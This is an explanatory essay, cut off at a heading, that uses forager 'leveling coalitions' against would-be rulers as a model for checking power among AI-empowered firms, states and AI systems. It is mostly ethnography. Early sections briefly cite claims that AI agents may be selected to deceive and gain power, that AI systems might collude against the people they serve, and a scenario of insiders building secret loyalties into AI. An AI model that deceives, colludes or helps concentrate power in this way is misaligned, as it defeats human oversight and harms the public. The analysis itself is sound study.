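# Forager Leveling Coalitions as a Model for Checking Power Among AI-Empowered Agents

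## What is a leveling coalition, and why compare it with AI?

In a leveling coalition, individually weaker members of a group join forces to restrain a stronger one. Primatologists use the term for such alliances among male baboons, and anthropologists use the idea to explain why many small bands of hunter-gatherers have lived without rulers. Dan Hendrycks (2023) applied it to artificial intelligence in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety, proposing that cooperating AI systems might hold down one that tried to seize power. A similar question arises about the people, companies and countries that command powerful AI. If one of them tried to rule the rest, could the others combine in time to stop it, as foragers seem to have done?

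### Dominance, coalitions and the reversed hierarchy

If five people share a house and one is bigger and more quarrelsome than the others, he may take the best room, eat whatever he finds in the fridge and decide when the others can have guests. The others give way because each of them faces him alone. *Hierarchy in the Forest* (Boehm, 1999) defines this kind of dominance as the power to intimidate someone and take something away, or to force another to do something. Christopher Boehm, an anthropologist who did fieldwork among both people and wild chimpanzees, thought the raw form of this power looked much the same in both.

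Now three of the housemates agree to refuse the big man's next order and to keep refusing. Nobody has become stronger, but he now faces three people at once, and that is a coalition. Pandit and van Schaik (2003), in *A model for leveling coalitions among primate males*, define a coalition as a coordinated attack by at least two individuals on one or more others, and call it leveling when all the partners rank below the target. The rank condition matters because some coalitions make the house worse. The big man could win over the second-biggest, for example, and the two of them could boss the other three.

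Leveling coalitions in baboons are temporary. Older, lower-ranking males gang up on a male in his prime, often over a fertile female, but the ranks generally stay the same afterward. Boehm thought that humans had made the arrangement permanent. Boehm, Barclay and colleagues (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, called the result a reverse dominance hierarchy, a group in which the rank and file together dominate anyone who would lead by command. On this view, a society of equals still has a hierarchy, with the many above the few who would like to be in charge.

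In the shared house, the equivalent would be the housemates' habit of watching for anyone who starts giving orders, including one of their own three, and stopping that person early. After a while the threat of being stopped is usually enough to deter people, so they seldom quarrel openly. This makes the habit hard to study, because a visitor may not be able to tell whether nobody wants to give orders or nobody dares to.

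Boehm calls the person the group puts down an "upstart", and he drew his examples from a survey of hundreds of bands and tribes. The AI cases require a wider term, so "would-be dominant" here means any person, group, firm, state or AI system that tries to command others without their consent. A sanction is any penalty the group imposes on a member, from teasing to expulsion or killing.

Erdal and Whiten were early critics of Boehm's account. They argued that foragers only soften an ordinary hierarchy, and they pointed to the leaders that bands do have. Boehm answered that equality lasts only where the flow of power has definitively reversed, so that followers control their leaders, and that followers who are sure of their control can safely keep a useful leader. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also bears on whether a group can leave a strong member in place and merely watch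 him, or must keep him subordinate.

### What a forager band is like

A forager band is a small, usually mobile camp of hunter-gatherers, from a handful of people to about a hundred. Average sizes in *Looking at the Camp*, a study of a Paleolithic engraving of huts, range from about 12 people for plant-gatherers in the season when they scatter to about 47 for hunters of land animals in the season when they come together. The Hadza of northern Tanzania, of whom only about 300 still live mainly on wild food, camp in groups of 20 to 30 and move every six to eight weeks as nearby food runs out. Anyone can move to another camp at any time, and according to *Evidence against the “anomalous-is-bad” stereotype in Hadza hunter gatherers*, only about one in five of a Hadza person's campmates stay the same from one year to the next. The whole camp shares meat from big game, while plants and small animals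 tend to stay closer to the household. In *Fiercely Egalitarian*, Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025) reviewed 666 paragraphs of ethnography on four African peoples (the Hadza, San, Mbuti and Okiek) and found people whom others respected and asked for advice, but no chiefs with the authority to command. A Hadza camp may be named after an elder man, but this gives him no particular influence.

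Band members were not necessarily equal in everything. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, find that the societies anthropologists call egalitarian are often unequal in seven domains, including gender, reproduction and social ties. Initiated Hadza men keep the most prized cuts of meat for themselves. Boehm limited his own claim to what he called the main political actors, meaning those who take part when the whole group makes a decision. They always include the adult men but only sometimes the women. Nobody in this group could give the others orders. That is a narrower achievement than equality, and it is the one relevant to a comparison with AI.

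Not all foragers lived like this. The anthropologist James Woodburn distinguished immediate-return foraging, in which people eat food soon after they obtain it, from delayed-return foraging, which relies on stores, built equipment or owned resources. The Okiek of Kenya and Tanzania are delayed-return foragers whose lineages own rights to the honey on their land, and Thomson and colleagues found fewer leveling practices among them than among the other three peoples. *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*, a study of foragers in the Philippines, warns that today's immediate-return groups do not represent all the hunter-gatherers of the past. Some of today's groups may survive only because they live on land that farmers did not want. Boehm believed that nearly everyone lived in egalitarian bands until about twelve thousand years ago, but other scholars dispute this. The comparison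 with AI does not depend on settling that dispute, because it requires only some groups that kept would-be rulers down and reasonable evidence of how they did it.

### Four conditions

The housemates' trick, if it works, depends on certain conditions, and a few of these recur in accounts of forager bands. Four seem most likely to matter for AI.

Parity of force means that no member is stronger than an alliance the others could actually form. Without it, the others can unite and still lose. Exit means leaving a group, service or relationship to escape someone's power. It matters because bullies lose their power over victims who move to another camp. Shared information means that members can see what someone trying to dominate them is doing and know that the others have seen it too. Each of them will want to know this before taking the risk of acting first. Little storable wealth means that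 people can accumulate, defend and pass on few goods, so they cannot use a temporary advantage, such as a run of good hunting, to hire helpers or pass it on to an heir.

The four are not equally well supported. Exit and the lack of storable wealth come straight from ethnography. Thomson and colleagues list residential mobility first among their six mechanisms and note that a camp which moves often can keep only what people can carry. Parity of force rests more on argument. Boehm partly credited egalitarian life to the invention of lethal hunting weapons, and Hendrycks makes the same point using a pistol as the example. Shared information has the least support. Thomson and colleagues describe people living so close together that quarrels come into the open while they are still small. Treating this as a general requirement for coalitions is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

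It is also possible that the conditions alone kept bands equal. Before Boehm, the anthropologist Morton Fried explained this equality largely by outside circumstances that held hierarchy down whatever anybody intended. If people could always leave and nobody could store anything, they may never have had much need to combine against anyone. The lesson for AI would then be to put more effort into keeping exits open and wealth spread out, and less into organizing alliances.

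### Who the would-be dominant might be

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent as a system that pursues complex goals with significant autonomy, planning and carrying out tasks in many steps and often using other software. As of late 2026, such agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the strongest publicly available models come from three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, raises the possibility that the few parties able to afford ever larger systems will capture all of the economic value those systems produce.

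The same essay cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who described advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a data center", and asks whether this country is ruled by the company that owns the data center or by the AI itself. The people who give the orders inside a company or a government are a third candidate, because they may have aims of their own.

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that big undertakings have always needed many human workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Their leaders had to persuade many people that the work was good, or at least acceptable. A small group with an AI workforce could skip that persuasion. The profile's examples include a head of state whose military AI answers to him personally, and company insiders who build secret loyalties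 into the systems they sell. In these cases, the person seeking dominance is inside an institution, and the weaker parties who might combine against him are his colleagues, officials and fellow citizens.

A whole firm or state could also pull far ahead of its rivals. According to the profile, no country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent. But AI that does AI research might improve itself, with each generation speeding up the next. The first developer to build such AI could open a capability gap, a difference between what its AI and its rivals' AI can do, that the others never close. The other firms and states would then be the natural members of a coalition to check it. An "AI-empowered agent" is any person, firm or state whose power comes largely from AI systems it controls.

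The remaining possibility is that an AI system acts for its own ends. Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and armies will favor AI agents that deceive people and gain power, whatever their makers intended. The coalition against such a system might include other AI systems, which has no parallel in a forager camp. The AI systems might then collude against the people they ought to serve.

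One of these cases can turn into another. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional scenario in which a company called Apex AI gets a head start in automating research. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of nine, and Apex secures three of the seats and supplies the council's software. Within a few years, executives at Apex and a partner company steer nearly every major decision, without having to seize anything by force. They control the systems that deliver news, briefings and personal AI advice, so hardly anyone can see clearly what is happening. In the forager comparison, a firm with a lead has become a handful of people in command, and the coalition that should have stopped them never formed because its potential members could not see why it was needed.

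### How far the analogy reaches

The comparison with AI is an analogy. Campmates know each other's faces and habits, and even the strongest hunter has to sleep and cannot run a thousand copies of himself, as an AI system could. If anything carries over to AI, it is the mechanism, in which many weaker parties notice a threat, can outweigh it together, and act before it grows too strong.

The motive may also carry over. Hendrycks quotes the anthropologist Harold Schneider as saying that all men would like to rule but would choose equality over being ruled. 80,000 Hours similarly counts the interests of today's powerful people as a reason for optimism, since most of them would lose out if one rival took everything. A billionaire or president who expects to lose has some reason to side with the weak.

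Boehm had already extended the idea beyond foragers. He saw the checks and balances of modern democracies as a formal, written version of what bands do informally, and he described Senator Joseph McCarthy as an upstart whom his own peers finally brought down. Hendrycks cites Boehm and explicitly applies the idea to AI under the heading "AI Leviathan". His coalition consists of AI systems, with help from humans. Applying the idea to rival firms and states, or to citizens facing their own government, is a further step, and most of the evidence for or against it comes from research on other subjects.

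Ethnographers recorded what particular groups did, mostly in the twentieth century and often in camps already in contact with farmers and states. Writers on AI describe capabilities and scenarios. Formal models provide a link between the two, since they can be used to calculate how strong an alliance has to be, though only under their own assumptions. *Dynamics of alliance formation and the egalitarian revolution* (2008), for instance, describes a threshold beyond which equality in a group becomes unavoidable, and links crossing it to larger brains and better political intelligence in our ancestors. Testing the model's predictions still required data on coalitions among dolphins, primates and human foragers.

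## How do forager bands stop a member from ruling?

Most of what outsiders know about forager politics comes from anthropologists who lived in the camps and recorded what happened when someone acted superior. The penalties they describe range from jokes to killing, and groups usually started with jokes. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* (Ronay, 2025) lists criticism, ridicule, disobedience, desertion, removal and assassination, and the ethnographies also describe ostracism and expulsion. None of the cases below covers the whole range, so this section follows an imagined man, a good hunter in a small camp who begins to boast, and asks at each stage what real groups did with such a person and what the groups lost by it.

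### Mocking the kill

The best-known example comes from the !Kung (Ju/'hoansi), a San people of the Kalahari. They told the anthropologist Richard Lee that a man who has killed a large animal should come home, sit down quietly and, when asked, say that he saw hardly anything. The others then know that he has killed something big. When they go to carry the meat home, they complain loudly that he has dragged them all that way for a heap of bones. A famous healer explained to Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to see himself as a chief and the rest as his servants, and "someday his pride will make him kill somebody." So they call the meat worthless to "cool his heart".

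Boehm, who retells this story in his 1999 book, points out that the campmates mock the hunter before he has ordered anyone about. He may never have thought of doing so, but they worry about what success might do to him. He plays down the kill beforehand because he knows they will mock him. The !Kung also keep the best hunters from presiding over the meat. The owner of the first arrow to hit the animal gets the credit and has to share out the meat, even if he stayed in camp that day. Men swap arrows often, so the job falls more or less at random.

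A hunter who came home boasting would be mocked on his first evening back. His campmates give up almost nothing by mocking him, since they enjoy the joke and still eat the meat. Because everybody joins in, nobody has to confront him alone.

### Criticism in groups

Lee's informants described how people ought to act. *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (Wiessner 2005) is the best source on what people actually said to each other, and it analyzes notes on 308 conversations. Polly Wiessner wrote down 152 of them in Botswana in 1974 and 156 in Namibia in 1996 and 1997. In blocks of three or four hours, she noted everything that groups of more than three people talked about, except when people were drunk. She had collected the notes for another purpose, so the sample is not random, and one offense could set off several of the conversations. The numbers therefore give only a rough picture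 of two periods in six villages.

Criticism came up in 171 of the conversations (56 percent), while only 22 conversations included praise. Wiessner suggests that the Ju/'hoansi avoid praise because it creates debts and differences in rank. Even a thank-you implies that sharing was something special. Of the criticisms, 22 percent were joking, mocking or mime, 41 percent were plain complaints, 35 percent were harsh, and 2 percent (four cases) involved violence.

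When someone neglected a relative, the relative usually complained alone (31 of 43 cases), but when someone acted like a "big shot", three or more people criticized them in all 29 cases. These figures are the closest thing in the literature to a direct count of leveling coalitions. The coalitions were small, with an average of about seven adults in a conversation where someone was criticized. Men and women were equally likely to criticize a big shot, though men were the targets of most criticism overall, 110 of 138 complaints in one tally.

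Wiessner also asked people which of their campmates they considered strong, meaning persuasive, capable and well connected. The strong were criticized about twice as often as people of average standing. People considered weak criticized them too, often to their faces. The strong mostly put up with it, and some deliberately got drunk or made fools of themselves to show that they were no better than anyone else. Wiessner thinks a little public criticism may have helped their reputations, because it made them look equal to others despite their greater influence and productivity. This fits Boehm's idea that followers who are sure of their control can safely keep a useful leader.

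When one person complained alone, there was no visible reaction 63 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent when a group complained. But even groups rarely got a quick change of behavior. In 124 cases of group criticism, the offender visibly reformed or promised to in 18, and the critics suffered consequences such as tense relations or an end to sharing in 11. These figures probably understate what criticism achieved, because notes on conversations leave out the boasts that people kept to themselves.

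Everyone present joined in the criticism in only 43 of 128 cases. Some people disagreed, some did not want to damage a friendship, and others held back so that the target would still have enough friends to stay in camp. The most respected landowner in a camp stayed out of 28 of the 45 conversations where he was present. Nobody punished people for staying out, and Wiessner had never seen that happen in all her years with the Ju/'hoansi. Enough people seem to join without the threat of punishment when joining has little downside, which is surprising if one expects a coalition to need a rule against shirkers.

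Two men in the study faced harsher sanctions. Each had repeatedly acted like a big shot, and each time the others began with jokes. When the jokes failed, they moved to harsh criticism over the following days. People then refused to share meat with one of the men, and he left for a few weeks until tempers had cooled. The other, a respected leader and cattle owner at the settlement of /Kae/kae, slaughtered one of his few cows and gave the meat away, explaining that the cow had been behaving dangerously. A boaster could therefore lose meat within days, while his critics had to put up with some unpleasant evenings.

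### Ignoring orders and replacing a leader

If the hunter puts up with the teasing and starts telling people what to do, the simplest response is to ignore him. In the 1960s the anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with the Utku, a band of fewer than three dozen Inuit in the Canadian Arctic, as the adopted daughter of a man named Inuttiaq. He was intense and assertive, and people were afraid of him. They had never seen him lose his temper and thought he might kill someone if he did. He led the band's Christian services and began telling the congregation to stand at certain points. They obeyed at first, but more and more of them stayed seated, and once most of them were ignoring him, he stopped giving the order.

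Boehm uses the episode to show that people who each fear a man can still defy him together. Standing up in church was no great burden, so Boehm assumes the band worried about where Inuttiaq's boldness might lead. But the rest of the band let him give orders to his wife and younger kinsmen, which they considered none of their business.

Removing a leader who already has a following takes longer. Wiessner watched one attempt in a Namibian village in the late 1990s. The leader had married into the group, and his skill at hunting, healing, music and settling quarrels had made him both its leader and its representative to the local wildlife conservancy. As he aged he grew self-centered, and the others accused him of taking more than his share and hiding it. The landowners and younger people spent months building a coalition to depose him, though much of their talk was about the tea and sugar he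 consumed in secret. Whenever his reputation was about to collapse, he won people back by killing a large animal and sharing it out, or by performing brilliantly for tourists. He died before they could remove him.

Opposing him caused the challengers moderate hardship. Sharing fell off for months, relations with his close relatives became tense, and people talked about splitting the camp, though they never did. But his case also shows that a leader who can keep supplying what people want may survive a long campaign against him, even when most of the village thinks he has become greedy.

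### Shunning and expulsion

Ostracism and expulsion are more serious because a forager depends on the others for food as well as company. Briggs experienced a mild form of ostracism. Sportsmen who had flown in by seaplane borrowed the band's two fragile canoes, ruined one and asked for the other. Briggs knew the Utku resented the borrowing, and she angrily told the visitors' guide that the band could not spare its last canoe. Inuttiaq, put on the spot, said the visitors could have it. For about three months afterward, people remained polite to Briggs but rarely visited her, and she learned why by reading a letter in which the band wished she would leave. They relented after a third party explained that she had been angry on their behalf.

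Briggs thought her temper was the problem, since the Utku regarded any display of anger as dangerous. Boehm thinks the problem was also political, because she had tried to make a decision for the whole band. He points out that Inuttiaq later told her, "I think you're a leader in your own country." Both may be right, but the case is weak evidence of what the Utku would do to one of their own who wanted power, because she was a foreigner and the quarrel rested partly on a misunderstanding.

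The Ju/'hoansi cases are better documented, but they concern offenses other than trying to rule. One of the best hunters in the area went into exile in the nearby hills after people decided that he had committed incest. His close kin kept visiting him and sometimes lived with him, and by 1996 he was again a respected member of the community. In another case, a village forced out a family because the wife drank and slept with men from a neighboring people, and the children ran wild. The villagers together refused to share with the family and asked Wiessner not to give them anything either. After the wife died, the village welcomed her husband and children back. Among the Mbuti of the Congo rainforest, according to Thomson and colleagues, a camp exiled someone it blamed for a series of deaths by witchcraft. Groups evidently had the means to expel someone who tried to dominate them, and ethnographers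 say that they sometimes did, but detailed accounts of such expulsions are scarce.

Expulsion would be a disaster for the imagined hunter, but it would also hurt the camp, which would lose one of its main suppliers of meat. In the cases that Wiessner followed, ostracism did little harm to most members of the coalition but a lot of harm to the offender's close relatives in the village. A family that expects this will argue for leniency or refuse to join the coalition. This may be one reason groups preferred to give offenders a way to return.

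### Killing

In another paper, Boehm describes the whole band as an ad hoc coalition that watches over its members and is prepared, in the last resort, to kill. The survey by Boehm and colleagues collects reports of such killings from several continents. In Australia, Aboriginal groups in parts of Arnhem Land killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them, and the Iliaura got rid of a quarrelsome man who was "strong in magic" by handing him over to a vengeance party from another people, the Arunta. In South America, some Yaruro killed a "chief" who was making his own deals with outsiders. The 1999 book also reports that the Netsilik Inuit executed a shaman when he began to dominate them. Most of these reports are only a line or two long, so it is hard to tell how many people agreed to the killing or whether a personal grudge lay behind it.

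Keeping anyone from ruling did not make the !Kung peaceful. Lee counted 22 killings between about 1920 and 1955 in a population of roughly 1,500, or about 42 a year per 100,000 people. That is around four times the United States rate in the worst years of the late twentieth century. Most of the killings came from fights and the revenge that followed, and only a few were executions.

The most famous execution was of a man named /Twi, who had killed before. One man shot him in the hip with a poisoned arrow. /Twi fought back, tore open a woman's cheek with a spear and shot her husband when he came to help her. Nobody came to /Twi's aid, because people had agreed that he had to die. The men shot him full of arrows, and after he died, both men and women stabbed his body with spears. Lee took this as a way of sharing responsibility for the killing.

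The group joined in late, however. The first man to attack faced /Twi more or less alone, and a woman and her husband were badly hurt before the group brought him down. Wiessner, citing Lee, notes that the victims of lethal violence among the !Kung were often bystanders or people drawn in after the quarrel began. Everyone in the imagined hunter's camp could share the risk of laughing at his meat, but the risk of killing him would fall on whoever attacked first and whoever happened to be nearby.

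The Iliaura avoided killing a domineering man themselves by giving him to outsiders. In societies where clans avenge their dead, a man's own clan can kill him without starting a feud. The anthropologist James Woodburn thought that an individual Hadza could safely kill a domineering man by stealth, because men have bows and poisoned arrows. If so, the killing would not require a coalition. Boehm and colleagues point out that killing was feasible in bands generally because the target had no bodyguards or loyal police.

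### How widespread the pattern was

In a survey he began in 1982, Boehm searched a large part of the world's ethnography for reports of groups restraining members who tried to dominate, or looked likely to, and found usable evidence in roughly fifty societies. He excluded some killings, such as those of supposed sorcerers among the Gebusi of New Guinea, because the ethnographer doubted that the killers were consciously singling out aggressive people. Because the sample was not random, the survey shows that the practice occurred in many unrelated places but can't be used to estimate what share of bands had it or how often they used it.

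In the 1999 book, Boehm says that several hundred forager ethnographies contain only a handful of detailed accounts of a political crisis. He explains that most fieldworkers stayed only a year or two, were studying something else and spoke the language imperfectly, and that a group that mocks people early may seldom have a crisis. These reasons are plausible, but the last one makes his theory difficult to test, because both quiet and quarrelsome camps fit it.

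From the survey, Boehm and colleagues argue that equality was deliberate. Earlier anthropologists had explained it by circumstances such as scattered food, the need to travel light or the ups and downs of cattle herding. Each explanation fits only some peoples, while equality among adult men appears among hunters, gardeners and herders alike. According to the article, these peoples all have small local groups and a disapproval of bossiness, which followers act on when a leader oversteps. The 1999 book describes each band as a moral community with a plan for how its members should live. It argues that they must keep working to preserve equality, because people are inclined to dominate as well as to resent domination. Whether the coalitions produced the equality, or mostly maintained an equality that circumstances had already created, is a separate question.

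Thomson and colleagues did the most systematic recent check, searching a large database of ethnographic texts for passages on leadership, wealth, status and social control. They found 666 paragraphs, dropped 123 that mentioned none of the practices they were looking for, and compared the other 543. A second coder went over a tenth of the paragraphs and agreed with the first about 81 percent of the time. The table shows, for each people, the share of paragraphs that mention each of the six mechanisms.

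| Mechanism | Mbuti (160 paragraphs) | Hadza (33) | San (307) | Okiek (43) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between camps | 24% | 48% | 30% | 5% |
| Open access to resources and roles | 29% | 21% | 41% | 26% |
| Sharing and giving | 24% | 30% | 36% | 19% |
| Leadership without command | 28% | 58% | 53% | 72% |
| Group decisions and settling disputes | 46% | 48% | 31% | 47% |
| Enforcing social norms | 72% | 48% | 45% | 30% |

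The percentages measure what ethnographers wrote about, not how strongly each people relied on a practice. For example, the Okiek have the highest figure for leadership, although they used fewer leveling practices than the others. The Hadza figures rest on only 33 paragraphs, and most of the ethnographers had read the same theories, so they may have been looking for the same things. Thomson and colleagues also warn that ethnographers are more likely to report a leveling practice than its absence. The low Okiek figure for moving camp does fit their system of lineage rights.

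The paper's main finding about coalitions is that in all three more immediate-return peoples, the Mbuti, Hadza and San, individuals combined to hold down anyone who acted as a superior. The supporting evidence is uneven. Among the Mbuti, anyone could stand in the middle of the camp and denounce an offender by name, which people found mortifying. The others might also imitate him with growing exaggeration until he laughed too. The San evidence includes Wiessner's conversations. For the Hadza, however, the paper's summary does not list ridicule and group disapproval among the sanctions. It describes people who mostly made decisions alone and relied on moving away and on everybody's fear of poisoned arrows. Woodburn wrote that they had no procedure for reaching joint decisions, though one of the paper's co-authors has seen Hadza groups deliberate. On this evidence, coalitions were a regular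 part of Mbuti and San life, and the Hadza may have managed largely without them.

A group can also want a domineering leader. Ronay reviews experiments in which people became more favorable to dominant leaders after being prompted to think about terrorist attacks or civil conflict, and argues that groups tolerate such leaders when facing rivals. The subjects were mostly citizens of modern states, so the findings may not apply to foragers. But foragers might be less willing to laugh at a domineering hunter when an enemy is nearby, so a man who wants to dominate has a reason to remind people of enemies.

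The later history of the Ju/'hoansi shows how much the system depended on people being able to sanction others at little risk to themselves. During the twentieth century the Ju/'hoansi settled in permanent villages and alcohol became easy to get. Wiessner reports an enormous rise in homicide between 1993 and 2003, along with other serious offenses, while the offenders "walked away with few consequences". People still disapproved, but confronting a violent drunk had become so dangerous that even those who used to speak up no longer would. The government began supporting councils of traditional leaders to deal with offenders instead.

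## Was it the coalition that kept bands equal?

The !Kung, the Mbuti and the Utku all joined together against people who acted superior, but this doesn't show that someone would have ended up ruling if they hadn't. Boehm thought someone would have. His main hypothesis was that ordinary members kept their autonomy by agreeing on moral rules and punishing offenders together, and he wrote that egalitarian society "would never have appeared in the absence of moral communities." A people who had no rulers and seldom acted together against anyone would be evidence against this claim, and the Hadza may be such a people.

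### Woodburn's independent foragers

James Woodburn, the anthropologist who described the Hadza as having no procedure for joint decisions, explained the absence of rulers differently. His *Egalitarian Societies* (1982), excerpted at length in P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies*, compares six immediate-return peoples, including the Hadza, the !Kung, the Mbuti and the Batek of Malaysia. He argued that people in these societies do not rely on any particular person for what they need to live, so nobody has much to threaten them with.

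A ruler would struggle to control food, for instance, because anyone in these societies can gather wild food, water and raw materials, both where they live and in other areas where they have ties. The !Kung describe the long-standing residents of an area as its owners, but in practice the owners cannot turn away a relative who comes to live there and observes a few rules of politeness. A ruler would also struggle to control who lives with whom, because people can leave a camp without economic penalty. By Richard Lee's count, about 13 percent of the !Kung moved permanently to another camp each year, and another 35 percent divided their time among two or three. Force would not help a ruler much either, because every man has hunting weapons and could kill him by stealth.

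In large Hadza camps, men spend far more time gambling than getting food, and they constantly win and lose knives, axes and metal-headed arrows. They cannot stake a hunting bow, the plain arrows used for birds and small animals, or the leather bag that holds a man's odds and ends. Woodburn noticed that these objects let a man feed and protect himself, and that he can replace them with materials found anywhere in the country. So a man can lose nearly everything else he owns without having to work for the winner.

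Hadza camps move in a similarly uncoordinated way. A few men announce that they are leaving and where they are going, and others often wait until the move has begun before deciding whether to follow. If one man in the camp were overbearing, his neighbors could each move away from him without having to agree on a response.

Woodburn thought that people had to maintain equality. He described the mockery of boastful hunters, and he pointed out that the rules against accumulating possessions covered even beads and arrow poison, which are so light that the need to travel cannot explain the rule. A newcomer's right to gather food is also a rule, and it works only if the residents respect it. So people maintained their independence partly by acting together. Woodburn and Boehm disagreed about what ultimately sustained equality. Boehm emphasized the group's readiness to punish, while Woodburn emphasized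 people's detachment from property, which could otherwise have made some of them dependent on others. Woodburn suspected that only simple hunting and gathering economies could maintain this detachment without becoming poorer.

### Equality as a by-product

Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden question whether foragers wanted equality. They find inequality in seven domains: bodily strength and skill, social ties, leadership, gender, age and knowledge, property and land, and reproduction. The Debrief's *New Study Debunks the Myth of Truly “Egalitarian” Societies in Human History* gives some of their examples. Strong men and skilled hunters often have more political influence and better marriage prospects. People with many relatives or allies get more help when they quarrel, fall ill or run short of food. Some groups recognize exclusive rights to trees or to stretches of coast.

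Foragers tolerated a lot of inequality, which suggests that they were not committed to equality for its own sake. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden conclude that most people were looking after their own status, autonomy and access to resources. They call a society egalitarian when its circumstances allow most individuals to succeed at this, and they see relative equality as a by-product of these individual efforts.

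This does not rule out coalitions. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden include status-leveling and collective decisions among the processes that keep people roughly equal, and a selfish person has good reason to help restrain a bully who may pick on him next. Their account explains this equality without assuming that people share a love of it. Their findings on social ties also suggest a weakness in coalitions, though this is an inference. People will find it harder to combine against someone with many relatives and friends, and those with few will have trouble finding partners.

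### What Hadza players did in private

*The 'I' in Egalitarianism* (Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues 2025; published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026) used a game to test whether the Hadza share because they privately prefer equal outcomes. In earlier games of this kind, players could usually only give, and foragers often kept more for themselves than Americans or Europeans did, which was puzzling because Hadza camps share food widely. The new game let players take as well as give.

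The researchers interviewed 117 Hadza adults in 2019, one at a time and away from the main camp. *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers* (Dolan, 2026) explains that each participant saw a photograph of themselves and a face-down photograph of an unnamed campmate, so that they knew the other player was real. There were twelve tokens, each worth a dried banana chip. In one version the participant started with eight tokens and the campmate with four, and in the other the numbers were reversed. The participant could then move the tokens in any way, so the possible results were the same in both versions.

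The starting point still made a large difference. Of those who began with eight tokens, 40.9 percent gave some away and 30 percent took more. Of those who began with four, 58.8 percent took from the campmate. Taking two would have made the shares equal, but many took more. Across both versions, the most common choice was to take everything, which participants did a little over a fifth of the time, according to Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*. The average result resembled the sharing that anthropologists see in Hadza camps only when participants started with less.

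Smith and colleagues conclude that widespread food sharing does not require a private preference for fairness. Other people's demands, or norms that others enforce, could sustain it. Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes, one of the researchers, favors the first explanation. In Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026), he describes a person with a big pile of food whose neighbor tells him, in effect, to hand some over. These exchanges are often between two people. If enough neighbors make such demands, the food spreads out without anyone organizing it.

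The experiment is better evidence about motives than about coalitions. The players chose anonymously, without the onlookers who normally make hoarding embarrassing, and dividing banana chips is very different from deciding whether to obey someone. Boehm also believed that people are inclined to dominate one another, so he would not have been surprised that many took everything when nobody could object. The results challenge only the idea that the group's ethos is a preference for equality that people keep when they are alone.

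In 2002 the anthropologist Frank Marlowe played three games with the Hadza that bear more directly on the question. The Hadza would reject a low offer made to themselves, but they rarely punished a person who had made a low offer to somebody else. A leveling coalition has to recruit people the would-be dominant has not yet harmed, and the Hadza in these games did not seem eager to join one. Among the Ju/'hoansi, by contrast, Wiessner found at least three critics in every case of big-shot behavior. Neither people had rulers. If the Hadza did stay equal mainly through individual demands, departures and the fear of arrows, then coalitions were not necessary everywhere, and Boehm's claim is too strong. But games played for small stakes are weak evidence of what people would do if someone started giving orders.

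### Groups where several things changed together

Comparing societies might show which condition mattered most. The Okiek, the delayed-return people in the study by Thomson and colleagues, used fewer leveling practices than the Hadza, Mbuti and San, but they also differed from them in nearly every other way that might matter. Okiek lineages owned the rights to honey and controlled who could live on their land. Sons inherited hives and livestock through the father's line, and families built up honey and cattle for trade and bride payments. A man who fell out with his lineage would have had to leave his hives behind, and he would probably have had a cool welcome elsewhere, since the Okiek regarded strangers as potential enemies. Councils of elders and circumcised men settled disputes and set compensation.

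Woodburn would say that property tied the Okiek to one another and that leveling then faded. A supporter of Boehm could reply that the Okiek show what happens when people stop combining against the better off. Thomson and colleagues suspect that land rights played a direct causal role, but they also describe the mechanisms as mutually reinforcing. Only one of the four peoples is delayed-return, so there is no way to separate the mechanisms. The Okiek had no chiefs either, so the contrast is only between more and less leveling.

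The same difficulty appears when one people changes over time. Some !Xun, a San people, developed central leaders and differences in wealth after they settled, but they had also begun to store food, compete for territory and share with fewer people. After the Lanoh of Malaysia resettled in larger communities in the late twentieth century, competition for leadership increased and elders claimed more say over the decisions of women and younger men. The ability to leave, food storage, group size and contact with the state may all have changed within a few years.

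Thomson and colleagues make a comparison with two other peoples that helps a little, though they acknowledge it is informal. The Datoga are herders who live alongside the Hadza, trade with them and sometimes marry them. Their homesteads may move often, but they have formal leaders, inherited wealth and large differences in nutrition between households. People in a Datoga homestead have few opportunities to join a different group, so moving does not free them from the man in charge. Mobility alone is evidently not enough, and the ability to choose one's company seems to be what matters. The Tsimane of Bolivia move less, farm as well as forage, and have rights to land, yet their communities decide by consensus and penalize people who boast or refuse to share. This suggests that shared norms can survive without much mobility. However, Tsimane families can still produce much of their own food,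 so they have kept some of the independence that Woodburn considered essential.

In *The Evolution of Equality*, McCall and Widerquist (2015) offer a way to combine the two accounts by distinguishing weak egalitarianism, in which nobody has much more power or wealth than anyone else, from strong egalitarianism, in which people also strictly enforce sharing and modesty. The weak form can come from flexible camps and from everyone's access to food and weapons. The strong form, they argue, developed to cope with the risk of going hungry. Among the Ju/'hoansi, for example, enforcing generosity protects hxaro, a system of gift exchange with partners in other territories, where people can go and live when food fails at home.

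On this view the Ju/'hoansi, whose leveling coalitions anthropologists have documented best, are an extreme case, and other bands may have stayed free of rulers with much less effort. The gift exchange also shows how coalitions and independence can support each other. By punishing stinginess at home, the Ju/'hoansi helped maintain the friendships that gave each of them somewhere else to live. This explanation is plausible, though some researchers doubt that insurance explains sharing, because the best hunters give away more food than they get back.

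### Who counted as equal

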